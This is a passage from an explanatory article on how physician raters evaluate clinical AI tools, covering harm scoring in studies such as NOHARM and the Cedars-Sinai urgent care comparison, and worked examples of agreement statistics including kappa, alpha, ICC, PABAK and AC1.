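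In NOHARM, though, the same three scores mean that omitting the action would do mild, moderate and severe harm. A panel can therefore be fully concordant while its members disagree about whether an omission would do mild or severe harm. Scores two points apart can also fall under different verdicts. For example, scores of 6, 7 and 8 are concordant, although the physician who gave the 6 is unsure whether the tool should recommend the action at all.

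The stricter figure is more informative. In 84% of options, the three scores were identical, or two matched and the third was one point away. If three physicians agreed only that an action belonged in the top group, and each then chose 7, 8 or 9 at random, they would always be concordant, but their scores would be that close only 56% of the time (15 of 27 combinations). The real physicians seem to have agreed on more than which group an action belonged in.

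Wu and colleagues classed harm as severe only if all three specialist physicians rated it severe, rather than relying on concordance. Otherwise they lowered the rating by one level, so scores of 9, 9 and 8 made an omission moderate. In the overall score, a severe error weighs three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one. The rule prevents one unusually anxious physician from causing an error to be classed as severe, but it also downgrades errors that two of the three physicians considered severe.

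Across the systems tested, following the advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The right baseline is no advice at all, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases because it omits everything the patient needs. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of that baseline, and the best system's was about one-thirteenth.

These are rates of potential harm on a chosen set of difficult consultations, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of injury in practice. The unanimity rule lowers the rates, while the strict automated grader, a language model that matched each answer to the list of options, raises them. Most of the physicians who set the harm levels practiced at academic medical centers, where doctors may expect more tests and referrals than a rural clinic would. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the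 percentages, although the confidence intervals have to allow for the small number of separate cases. A randomized trial of physicians using AI accompanied the benchmark, and the trial's results bear more directly on patient care.

### Turning several verdicts into one

NOHARM's unanimity rule is one of several ways to combine experts' judgements. The choice of method can change a score more than using a better tool would. In the hospital's evaluation, physicians A and B rejected the same 3 outputs, B alone rejected another 3, and A alone rejected another 2. The third physician rejected 2 of the 5 disputed outputs.

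| Rule | Outputs rejected | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both physicians must reject | 3 | 6% |
| A third physician settles disputes | 3 + 2 = 5 | 10% |
| One rejection is enough | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 16% |

Every row has the same outputs and the same clicks from A and B. "Unanimous" describes both the first row and the last, because a hospital can require unanimity to reject an output or to accept it. Evaluators who report "unanimous physician review" therefore have to state which rule they used.

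With yes-or-no verdicts, the third-physician rule always gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because A and B already form a majority whenever they agree. The hospital therefore needed only 105 readings (50 × 2 + 5), instead of 150, to get the same verdicts as three full sets of ratings. But this meant that nobody rechecked the 42 outputs that A and B both accepted.

The best rule depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If the hospital is looking for dangerous advice, it should take a single rejection seriously, because physicians often overlook errors and one who objects may have seen an error that a colleague missed. However, this rule becomes stricter as the panel grows. If five physicians each had an independent 10% chance of rejecting a reasonable output, at least one would reject it 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). For matters of taste, such as whether an answer is too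 long, a majority rule is more sensible. In either case, the hospital should choose the rule before it sees the ratings. Otherwise, it could report whichever of the three rates looks best.

A third rater's job is less straightforward when responses are scored on a scale. In Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues' study, two physicians gave different scores to 125 of the 360 responses, usually by a point or two. The researchers averaged most of these scores. They sent only the 18 responses with the largest gaps, of 3 to 8 points, to a third physician, whose score replaced the average. If the first two physicians had given 10 and 18 and the third gave 8, the response would get 8, which is lower than either of the first two scores. Taking the median would give 10 and would not let one person decide. The choice made little difference here because it affected only 18 of the 360 responses, and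 the researchers saw no sign that adjudication had shifted the overall pattern.

Unlike voting, discussion can bring out a fact that only one rater noticed. If rater A rejected an output because of a drug allergy on page 4 of the chart, rater B may change their vote after hearing about it. The eye specialists whose majority vote missed tiny lesions caught more of them by discussing the cases. But a group may follow its most senior or most confident member. Scores given after a discussion are no longer independent, so evaluators who want to measure agreement have to save the earlier scores too.

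Larger panels often use a Delphi procedure to limit the influence of confident members. Experts usually rate an item privately, see a summary of the group's ratings and reasons, and then rate it again, sometimes for several rounds. *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, a study of the reference tool ClinicalKey AI, recruited 41 physicians and pharmacists and settled disagreements using both the most common score and a modified Delphi procedure. Panels take a lot of expert time and can produce a consensus even when good doctors would answer the question differently.

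### The Cedars-Sinai urgent care study

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) involved many of these choices. The study compared software's initial suggestions with physicians' final decisions at a virtual clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles. Patients first answered about 25 questions in a chat with the software, which was made by the company K Health. The software combined the answers with the patient's medical record and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the decisions.

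The clinic had 1,023 visits for acute symptoms over about a month in summer 2024. The researchers kept the 733 that involved respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, for which the software had been accurate in earlier work. They removed 94 with incomplete records, 133 in which the software had withheld its advice because its confidence was too low, and 45 in which the clinician was not a physician. That left 461 visits.

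In 262 of these visits, the software and the physician agreed on everything the researchers compared, including the type of diagnosis, the drugs and doses, the tests and the referrals. In the other 199, they differed on at least one point. Adjudicators reviewed all 199 but only a random 85 of the 262, because each review took about 20 minutes. Disagreements therefore made up 70% of the reviewed visits but only 43% of all visits, so the researchers counted each of the 85 about three times (262/85 = 3.08).

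Checking some of the agreed cases improves on the hospital's procedure. It was especially necessary here because the physicians could scroll down to see the software's advice before they decided. Nobody knows how often they did. In some of the 262 agreements, they may have followed the software, perhaps when it was wrong. The study therefore cannot show how the software compares with physicians working without it.

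Two adjudicators, from a group of four experienced physicians, independently scored the software and the treating physician on a four-level scale. If their scores for either one were more than one level apart, a third adjudicator joined and the three discussed the case. They sought a consensus but did not have to reach one, and each recorded a final score.

| | Software | Treating physicians |
|---|---|---|
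| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The adjudicators scored the software and the physician equally in 67.9% of cases, the software higher in 20.8% and the physician higher in 11.3%. The software did better at following guidelines and ordering tests, while the physicians did better when a patient's story changed during the visit and sent fewer people to the emergency department unnecessarily. The software gave its advice before the video visit, but the adjudicators read the transcript, so they sometimes marked the software down for missing details that came up only during the visit.

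Visits for urinary symptoms were about a fifth of the total but account for roughly two-thirds of the software's net advantage. The software scored higher in 40.8% of these cases and the physicians in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, the figures were much closer, at 15.9% and 11.7%. The scoring instructions probably contributed to the urinary gap. One of the researchers' examples of "inadequate" care is failing to order a urine test and culture for a patient with recurrent urinary infections. A physician who treats such a patient without ordering the tests loses two levels, a penalty that software avoids if it always orders them. Adjudicators who were less strict about cultures might have found a much smaller gap.

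Arman Shahriar, a resident physician, criticized the headlines about the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* (Shahriar). The adjudicators knew which advice came from the software. K Health paid for the study, its employees took part in the adjudication, and eight employees were authors. The comparison also left out 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (21%) in which the software did not give full advice, though physicians still had to treat those patients. The exclusion is fair if the claim is about the advice the software gave, but it rules out a general claim that AI beats doctors.

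Shahriar also pointed to the number of large disagreements. A third adjudicator had to join in 114 of the 199 visits in which the software and physician differed, even though the complaints were simple. The paper does not report how often the discussions reached a consensus, or whether they tended to favor the software or the physicians. This is a serious gap because those 114 visits supply much of the evidence on whether the software or the physicians did better. The study's figure for agreement between adjudicators does not fill the gap, since it is based on the final scores, which came after the discussions.

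Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say they could not blind the adjudicators because the software's structured recommendations looked so different from the physicians' notes, and that the frequent need for a third adjudicator suggests the judgements were partly subjective. They add that the adjudicators had transcripts but no video, that nobody followed up the patients, and that the data came from one center. They conclude only that AI may have a role in assisting physicians in virtual urgent care, and the study supports that. But a ten-point lead in "optimal" ratings, from unblinded raters with ties to the company, is weak evidence that the software made better decisions.

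### When the experts cannot settle an answer

Adjudicators scored every case they received in the Cedars-Sinai study, but in other studies some items never get a score. Moll and colleagues began with 500 patient-question pairs, five for each of 100 patients. Two of four oncologists independently answered each question, and they could abstain if the record did not clearly support an answer.

The two oncologists agreed on 326 of the 500 questions (65.2%). The researchers excluded the 29 questions on which both abstained and sent the remaining 145 to a senior hematologist, who saw the two answers side by side, checked the record and could choose either answer or write a new one. The hematologist settled 143 and abstained on 2. This left 469 questions for scoring the AI systems, with 31 (6.2%) excluded.

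The low rate of direct agreement, 65.2%, understates how much the oncologists agreed. Of the 143 settled disputes, 56 involved answers that meant the same thing in different words or formats. Counting those as agreement would raise the rate to 76.4%. Another 52 involved a slip that would not have changed the patient's care. Only 12 could have led to different treatment. In most of the others, the question or record was ambiguous, one oncologist had given more detail, or one had abstained.

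The same hematologist drafted the questions and later classified the main system's errors, and was not formally blinded to its performance. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased judgements of which errors were clinically significant. Another physician reclassified 46 of the 115 mismatches without seeing the original labels, and mostly agreed with them.

The exclusions are harder to check. When two oncologists cannot answer a question from the record, the record is probably incomplete or contradictory. A good tool would report this, but if the question is dropped, the evaluation does not penalize a tool that gives a confident answer instead. The remaining questions have clearer evidence, so they are probably easier for the tool as well.

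The best system's average score was 80.1% on the 469 questions that remained after 31 were excluded. Its score on all 500 would have been 75.1% if it had failed every excluded question, or 81.3% if it had answered them all well. Leaving questions out is defensible when no correct answer exists, but doctors will ask such questions in practice. Evaluators can keep them by treating "the record does not say" as the correct answer, or at least report the lowest and highest possible scores.

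The hospital would have the same problem if it had no third physician and dropped the 5 disputed outputs. The tool's score would rise from 90% (45 of 50) to 93.3% (42 of 45), although its advice would be the same. If the hospital instead kept the 5 in the count as unresolved, it would report a range of 84% to 94% acceptable (42 to 47 of 50).

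## Measuring agreement beyond chance

Physicians A and B gave the same verdict on 45 of the hospital's 50 outputs, so their observed agreement is 90%. But if B had clicked "acceptable" for all 50 without reading them, the two would still have agreed on 45, because A accepted 45.

Two raters who accept nearly every output will often agree, even if their judgments are unrelated. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives the arithmetic for experts who label items "appropriate" or "inappropriate". If two raters each use both labels half the time and their judgments are unrelated, they will agree on 50% of items. If each instead calls 80% of items appropriate, they will agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A reader therefore needs to know how often each rater used each label to tell whether 68% agreement is better than chance.

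### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, proposed a correction in his 1960 paper *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*. (A nominal scale has categories with no order, such as blood groups.) Cohen took the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement and divided it by the largest amount possible. Perfect agreement is 1, so the largest possible excess is 1 minus chance agreement:

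kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the hospital, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A accepted 42 + 3 = 45 outputs (90%) and rejected 5 (10%). B accepted 42 + 2 = 44 (88%) and rejected 6 (12%).
2. Observed agreement is (42 + 3) / 50 = 0.90.
3. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept an output with probability 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792, and both would reject it with probability 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012.
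4. Chance agreement is 0.792 + 0.012 = 0.804.
5. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49.

Counting outputs gives the same result. Chance alone would produce about 40.2 matches in 50. A and B agreed on 45, which is 4.8 more than chance, and the most they could have exceeded chance by is 9.8.

"Chance" is a baseline in which A and B keep their overall acceptance rates but their verdicts on any one output are unrelated. It does not mean that anyone guessed. The formula also assumes that the raters worked separately. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) point out in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* that kappa suits ratings in which every disagreement is equally serious.

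A kappa of 1 means that the raters gave the same verdict on every item. A rejected 5 outputs and B rejected 6, so they had to differ on at least one. With those totals, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.90.

A kappa of 0 means that two raters agreed exactly as often as expected by chance. The hurried version of B, who accepts everything, has a kappa of 0 because chance agreement is 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, the same as observed agreement. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a similar comparison. One pair of observers agreed on 80% of subjects and had a kappa of 0.37, while another pair agreed on 68% but had a kappa of 0.

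A negative kappa means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance. If A's 5 rejections and B's 6 had fallen on 11 different outputs, the two would have agreed on 39 of 50 (78%), and kappa would have been −0.12. A clearly negative value suggests a mistake, such as one rater reading the scale upside down.

The hospital's 0.49 therefore means that agreement between A and B was about halfway between chance and perfect. It measures how well one physician's verdicts match another's, not the reliability of the final count of 45 acceptable outputs, which also depended on a third physician.

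Kappa also doesn't show the direction of disagreement between raters. Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız (2026), in *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management*, asked four language models how to manage blood-thinning drugs before surgery in 100 invented cases. Two anesthesiologists, who did not know which model wrote each response, judged whether they would apply each recommendation in practice. For DeepSeek, one said they would apply 46 of the recommendations and the other 59. They agreed on 85 of the 100, and kappa was 0.704.

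From those totals, the second anesthesiologist must have accepted 14 responses that the first rejected, and rejected only one that the first accepted. Kappa would still have been about 0.70 if the 15 disagreements had split 8 to 7, but the remedy would have been different. When one rater is consistently stricter, the two can probably agree on a standard before they rate more cases. Disagreements that go both ways are more likely to come from ambiguous cases or careless reading.

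### Partial credit on ordered scales

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 as much as one between 1 and 5. In 1968, Cohen introduced weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when scores are close. The formula is the same, except that each pair of scores counts toward agreement according to a weight between 0 and 1.

Two sets of weights are common. For a scale with k points and two scores that are d points apart:

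- linear weight = 1 − d / (k − 1)
- quadratic weight = 1 − d² / (k − 1)²

On a five-point scale, scores one point apart get a linear weight of 0.75 and a quadratic weight of about 0.94. Scores two points apart get 0.50 and 0.75. Quadratic weights therefore penalize small differences much less.

Fleiss and colleagues made up a table of 200 cases that two raters had sorted into three categories. Suppose that the categories are "acceptable", "needs changes" and "unacceptable":

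| | Rater 1: acceptable | Rater 1: needs changes | Rater 1: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 2: acceptable** | 106 | 10 | 4 |
| **Rater 2: needs changes** | 22 | 28 | 10 |
| **Rater 2: unacceptable** | 2 | 12 | 6 |

The raters matched exactly on 140 cases (70%) and were one step apart on 54 (27%). Chance would produce exact matches in 47.5% of cases and one-step differences in 40%, given the row and column totals.

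- With no partial credit, kappa is (0.70 − 0.475) / (1 − 0.475) = 0.43.
- With linear weights, a one-step difference earns half credit. Observed agreement becomes 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.835, and chance agreement becomes 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. Kappa is 0.16 / 0.325 = 0.49.
- With quadratic weights, a one-step difference earns three-quarters credit. Observed agreement is 0.9025, chance agreement is 0.775, and kappa is 0.1275 / 0.225 = 0.57.

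Partial credit raises both observed and chance agreement, so it does not always raise kappa. It does here because most of the raters' disagreements were small.

Fleiss and colleagues instead based their weights on how serious each confusion was, regardless of the order of the categories. They gave no credit for confusing the first category with the second, 0.67 for the second with the third, and 0.44 for the first with the third, which produced a kappa of 0.51. The same 200 pairs of ratings can thus produce four different kappas between 0.43 and 0.57.

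The gap can be wider in practice. In the blood-thinner study, the two anesthesiologists also scored up to five parts of each response from 1 ("completely inappropriate") to 5 ("fully appropriate"). Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız reported kappa both without weights and with quadratic ones:

| What the physicians scored | Exact agreement | Kappa, unweighted | Kappa, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
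| DeepSeek's choice of anesthesia | 79.2% | 0.393 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning | 83.0% | 0.730 | 0.852 |
| Claude's choice of anesthesia | 91.0% | 0.710 | 0.946 |
| Qwen's timing for stopping the drug | 97.0% | 0.775 | 0.963 |

Of all the physicians' scores, 92.7% were a 1 or a 5, the ends of the scale. Shuffling one physician's scores for Claude's anesthesia choices would therefore pair many 1s with 5s. The real disagreements were much smaller. Across the study, the two physicians scored a response on opposite sides of the midpoint in only 12 of 1,903 pairs, and every other disagreement was at most two points. Quadratic weights count gaps that small as mostly agreement, which is why Claude's kappa rises from 0.71 to 0.95 when they are used.

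The physicians' scores for DeepSeek's choice of anesthesia had the lowest kappa in the study with either method. They scored this choice in only 53 cases, because DeepSeek recommended postponing surgery in the other 47. Both physicians gave all 53 choices at least a 3, and 86 of the 106 scores were a 5. They disagreed only about whether the advice was borderline, appropriate or fully appropriate, so even this low kappa is only weak evidence that the advice was unsafe.

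Quadratic weights are reasonable when the steps on a scale are roughly equal in importance. On a scale like this one, the step from 2 ("inappropriate") to 3 ("borderline or acceptable") matters more than the step from 4 to 5, but linear and quadratic weights treat the two steps alike. An evaluator who cares mainly about unacceptable advice could give no credit when one score is 2 or lower and the other is 3 or higher. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the ratings and also report the unweighted figure, as Durmuş and Bulun Yediyıldız did.

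### More raters, missing ratings and numeric scores

Cohen's formula handles two raters. *Beyond kappa*, by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), reviews the many extensions that followed. Most kappa-type measures start from the same observed agreement but define chance agreement differently, as Gwet shows by comparing several of them in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*.

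With five raters, one could calculate kappa for each of the ten possible pairs and take the average. Joseph Fleiss's 1971 method is more common. For each case, it finds the share of rater pairs that agree. If r raters judge a case and rₖ of them choose category k, that share is

agreement on one case = sum over categories of rₖ(rₖ − 1) / [r(r − 1)]

If four of five raters call a response safe and one calls it unsafe, the share of rater pairs who agree is (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. With a 3–2 split, it is 0.4. The observed agreement is the average of this share over all cases. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss pooled everyone's ratings, found the overall share in each category, squared those shares and added them. Kappa is then calculated with the usual formula.

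Because Fleiss' kappa pools the ratings, it treats raters as interchangeable, so different people can rate different cases as long as every case gets the same number of ratings. Pooling also makes it not quite a generalization of Cohen's kappa. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, notes that with two raters it becomes Scott's pi, an older coefficient. The difference from Cohen's kappa is usually tiny. A and B together accepted 89 of 100 ratings, so pooled chance agreement is 0.89² + 0.11² = 0.8042, compared with 0.804 for Cohen's kappa, and the coefficient is 0.489 instead of 0.490. The difference grows when one rater is much stricter than the other.

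Ratings are often missing in practice, because a physician runs out of time or skips a case outside their specialty. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* calls this an important problem that the literature often overlooks. Klaus Krippendorff's alpha handles it by counting disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha compares the observed disagreement between ratings of the same case with the disagreement expected between ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. For the hospital, observed disagreement is 5/50 = 0.10. The pool contains 89 acceptances and 11 rejections, so two ratings drawn from it would differ with probability 2 × 89 × 11 / (100 × 99) = 0.198. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.198, which is again 0.49.

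A case with three ratings contributes three pairs to alpha, each weighted less so that cases with many ratings do not dominate. A case with one rating contributes none. Alpha also works for ordered and numeric scales if evaluators replace "same or different" with a distance, such as the squared difference between two scores. It still assumes that whether a rating is missing is unrelated to what the verdict would have been. When raters abstain because a record is confusing, as the oncologists in the myeloma study could, they would probably have disagreed on the missing ratings, which makes alpha too high.

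For numeric scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Scores in a study vary for three reasons: some outputs are better than others, some raters are more generous than others, and individual scores contain leftover noise. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + leftover variance)

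This version measures absolute agreement, so it is lower when one rater scores more generously than another. Suppose one physician scores three outputs 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the outputs identically, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the second physician always scores exactly one point lower. Some researchers use a "consistency" version, which leaves out the variance between raters and would give these two physicians an ICC of 1. The consistency version is fine for ranking tools that the same physicians have all scored, but not for deciding whether a tool has passed a fixed threshold, such as an average of 4.

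| Ratings | Measure | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, categories without order | Cohen's kappa | Every disagreement is equally serious |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa | The weights match the seriousness of each disagreement |
| Several raters, categories without order | Fleiss' kappa | Raters are interchangeable, and each case has the same number of ratings |
| Any number of raters, some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Raters are interchangeable, and gaps are unrelated to the verdicts |
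| Numeric scores | ICC (absolute agreement) | Equal steps on the scale, and raters who represent a larger group |

The ICC and quadratic-weighted kappa are usually close, because both penalize the squared difference between two scores. For DeepSeek's anesthesia choices, the ICC was 0.631 and the kappa was 0.627.

### One rater or the average of five

Yu, Huang and colleagues (a different team from MYCIN's) put 42 patient questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (2026). Five clinicians scored all 252 responses without knowing which chatbot had written them. They first practiced together on 30 other responses, but they scored the study responses independently, and nobody replaced their scores with a consensus.

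Fleiss' kappa was 0.854 for the yes-or-no verdict on safety. By majority vote, about 12% of the responses were potentially unsafe. If the individual verdicts had the same mix, two clinicians picked at random would have agreed on about 79% of responses by chance, and the kappa implies that they actually agreed on about 97%.

Empathy, scored from 1 to 5, has two ICCs in the study. The ICC is 0.552 for a single clinician's score and 0.860 for the average of all five clinicians' scores.

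Averaging helps because the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Treat each score as a true value plus an error, where the true value varies between responses with variance T and the errors have variance E. The reliability of one rater's score is

R = T / (T + E)

Averaging m raters leaves the true value alone. If their errors are independent, it divides the error variance by m, so the reliability of the average is

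Rₘ = T / (T + E/m) = mT / (mT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E turns T into R and E into 1 − R. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists, Charles Spearman and William Brown, published separately in 1910:

Rₘ = mR / [1 + (m − 1)R]

For empathy, that is 5 × 0.552 / (1 + 4 × 0.552) = 2.76 / 3.208 = 0.860, which matches the published figure. The figures for accuracy also fit, with 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for the average of five.

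The formula also gives the reliability of panels that the researchers did not use:

| Clinicians averaged | Reliability of the empathy score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.860 |
| 10 | 0.925 |

Yu and colleagues treated 0.75 as acceptable. Three clinicians would have been enough to reach that level, while one would have fallen well below it. Increasing the number of clinicians from five to ten would have doubled the work and raised the value by less than 0.07.

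The right figure to report depends on whether evaluators use one rater's scores or an average across several. Yu and colleagues compared the chatbots on five-clinician averages, so 0.860 is appropriate there. But a hospital that had one physician use the empathy scale could expect no more than about 0.55. Reporting only the higher figure makes a rating form look more reliable than it is when one person uses it.

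The assumption of independent errors matters because averaging scores does not remove a mistake that all the clinicians share. If all five overlook the same drug interaction, that mistake is counted in T as part of the response's true quality, and reliability goes up.

An ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ. The six chatbots' median empathy scores ranged from 3.4 to 4.6, and this spread adds to the variance between responses. A hospital testing a single tool would probably see less variance. If the variance between responses were half as large and the clinicians were just as consistent, the single-rater ICC would fall from 0.552 to about 0.38 (0.276 / 0.724).

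The rating form also affects reliability. A single clinician's score on each of three detailed checklists of information quality had a reliability of 0.841 to 0.855, compared with 0.552 to 0.678 for single overall scores of accuracy, empathy and general quality. Two of the checklists have 16 and 20 items, and adding up many items cancels errors much as averaging many raters' scores does. But the third was just as reliable with only four items, such as whether the response gives a date or names its sources. Clinicians can check those facts, whereas they rate empathy by impression. Rewriting a vague scale may therefore be a cheaper way to improve reliability than hiring more raters, provided the new items still measure what the hospital cares about.

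### The Landis and Koch labels

Researchers often translate kappa into words. The most common labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Above 0.80 |
| Substantial | Above 0.60, up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Above 0.20, up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
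| Poor | Negative |

On this scale, the hospital's 0.49 is "moderate". Landis and Koch called the cutoffs "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, each reviewed the records of patients from both cities and sorted the patients into four groups, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same group for 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale.

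That example was not about how much agreement a medical decision needs, so the labels are a poor standard for acceptable agreement. They also depend on choices made in the analysis, such as how to weight disagreements. The two anesthesiologists' agreement on DeepSeek's anesthesia choices was "fair" without weights (0.393) and "substantial" with quadratic weights (0.627), though both values were calculated from the same scores.

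The number of categories has a similar effect. In one of their own analyses, Landis and Koch merge "certain" with "probable" multiple sclerosis, and "possible" with "doubtful". For the Winnipeg patients, this raises kappa from 0.21 to 0.41, from the bottom of "fair" to the bottom of "moderate", even though the neurologists' diagnoses are the same. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so two equally careful pairs of raters can get different labels on different sets of cases.

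Authors apply the labels inconsistently. Yu and colleagues describe their safety kappa of 0.854 as "substantial", but Landis and Koch put values above 0.80 in the next category up, "almost perfect".

The labels are of some use because most readers don't know whether 0.49 is high or low, and a shared vocabulary stops authors from calling 0.15 "good". But a label doesn't show what the raters disagreed about, and a few dozen cases are rarely enough to determine which label applies. The hospital would learn more by printing its two-by-two table next to the kappa and reading the 5 disputed outputs. If A and B differed over wording, a kappa of 0.49 is probably tolerable. If they differed over whether a dose was safe, the hospital should clarify the rubric and have both physicians rate the outputs again, even with a kappa of 0.85.

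## When agreement is high and kappa is low

Physicians A and B gave the same verdict on 90% of the hospital's outputs, but their kappa was only 0.49. In two 1990 papers, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa. The first is that raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa, as A and B did. The second is that raters who reject outputs at different rates can have a higher kappa than raters who reject them at similar rates.

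### Rare failures and low kappa

Suppose A and B had instead rated a much worse tool, both accepting 22 outputs, both rejecting 23 and again disagreeing on 5.

| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's tool | 42 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 90% | 80.4% | 0.49 |
| Worse tool | 22 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

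Only chance agreement has changed. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, equals 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement. With 5 disputes each, both tools have an observed disagreement of 0.10. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80 for the worse tool and 1 − 0.10/0.196 = 0.49 for the hospital's tool.

High agreement with low kappa is very common in safety evaluations, because a tool that a hospital is seriously considering should rarely fail. Suppose the hospital's tool improved until A and B each rejected only 2 of 50 outputs, with one rejected by both. They would agree on 48 of 50, or 96%, but kappa would be only 0.48. Chance agreement would be 92%, so even one disputed output would lower kappa a lot.

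### Raters with different rejection rates

The other paradox needs more disputes to show up clearly. In both rows of this table, A and B accept 24 outputs together, reject 6 together and disagree on 20:

| How the 20 disputes split | Rejected by A | Rejected by B | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rejected only by A, 10 only by B | 16 | 16 | 60% | 56.5% | 0.08 |
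| All 20 rejected only by B | 6 | 26 | 60% | 48.5% | 0.22 |

With two labels and a fixed average rejection rate, chance agreement is highest when both raters reject equally often. A gap of g between their rates lowers it by g²/2. Here the gap is 40 percentage points, which lowers chance agreement by 0.40²/2 = 0.08, from 56.5% to 48.5%. Warrens proved in *A Formal Proof of a Paradox Associated with Cohen's Kappa* that the effect also occurs with more than two categories.

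Kappa is higher in the second row because A's and B's verdicts are more closely related there. In the first row, A and B each reject 16 outputs, and 6 of these are the same. If they had rejected outputs at random, about 5 would be the same (16 × 16/50), so there is almost no sign that they are noticing the same faults. In the second row, B rejects all 6 of the outputs that A rejects, compared with about 3 expected by chance. B looks like a stricter version of A. But the hospital would still have a serious problem, because the tool's failure rate would be 12% according to A and 52% according to B.

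The effect nearly disappears when there are few disputes. If all 5 disputes in the hospital's real table had gone the same way, kappa would have been 0.50 instead of 0.49. When a tool rarely fails, the rarity of failures distorts kappa much more than the direction of the disputes does.

### Three proposed remedies

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own suggestion was to report agreement on each verdict separately. De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend the same. If a is the number of outputs that both raters accept, d the number that both reject, and b and c the two kinds of dispute, then

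- agreement on "acceptable" = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 84/89, or 94%
- agreement on "unacceptable" = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 6/11, or 55%

The second figure is the chance that, for a rejection picked at random, the other physician also rejected the output. A rejected 5 outputs and B rejected 6, which makes 11 rejections. In 6 of those 11, the other physician had also rejected the output, so the chance is 55%.

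The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, is the value that kappa would take if observed agreement stayed the same but both raters used each verdict half the time. For two categories, it is simply twice the observed agreement minus 1, so the hospital's is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that Byrt and colleagues, who proposed it in 1993, also wanted researchers to report two indexes alongside kappa. The prevalence index is (a − d)/n, here 39/50 = 0.78. The bias index is (b − c)/n, here 1/50 = 0.02. Together, these three numbers determine kappa:

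kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) / (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

For the hospital, kappa is (0.80 − 0.6084 + 0.0004) / (1 − 0.6084 + 0.0004) = 0.49. The formula shows both paradoxes. For a given PABAK below 1, a lopsided mix of verdicts lowers kappa, and a difference between the raters' rejection rates raises it.

PABAK's weakness is that it contains no information beyond observed agreement and relies on the assumption that A and B would still agree 90% of the time if half the outputs were bad. Nobody knows whether they would, because most of their agreement came from outputs that both accepted.

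Gwet proposed AC1, short for "agreement coefficient", which keeps the form of kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

1. Gwet assumes that chance agreement happens only when at least one rater is unsure and flips a fair coin. The two raters then agree half the time.
2. Coin flips push the verdicts toward an even split, so Gwet takes an even split as a sign of random rating. If p is the average share of outputs that the raters accept, the estimated share of outputs with a random rating is 4p(1 − p). For the hospital, it is 4 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.39.
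3. Chance agreement is half of that, or 0.196.
4. AC1 is (0.90 − 0.196) / (1 − 0.196), or about 0.88.

The same 50 pairs of verdicts therefore give a kappa of 0.49, a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.88.

### The dispute over AC1

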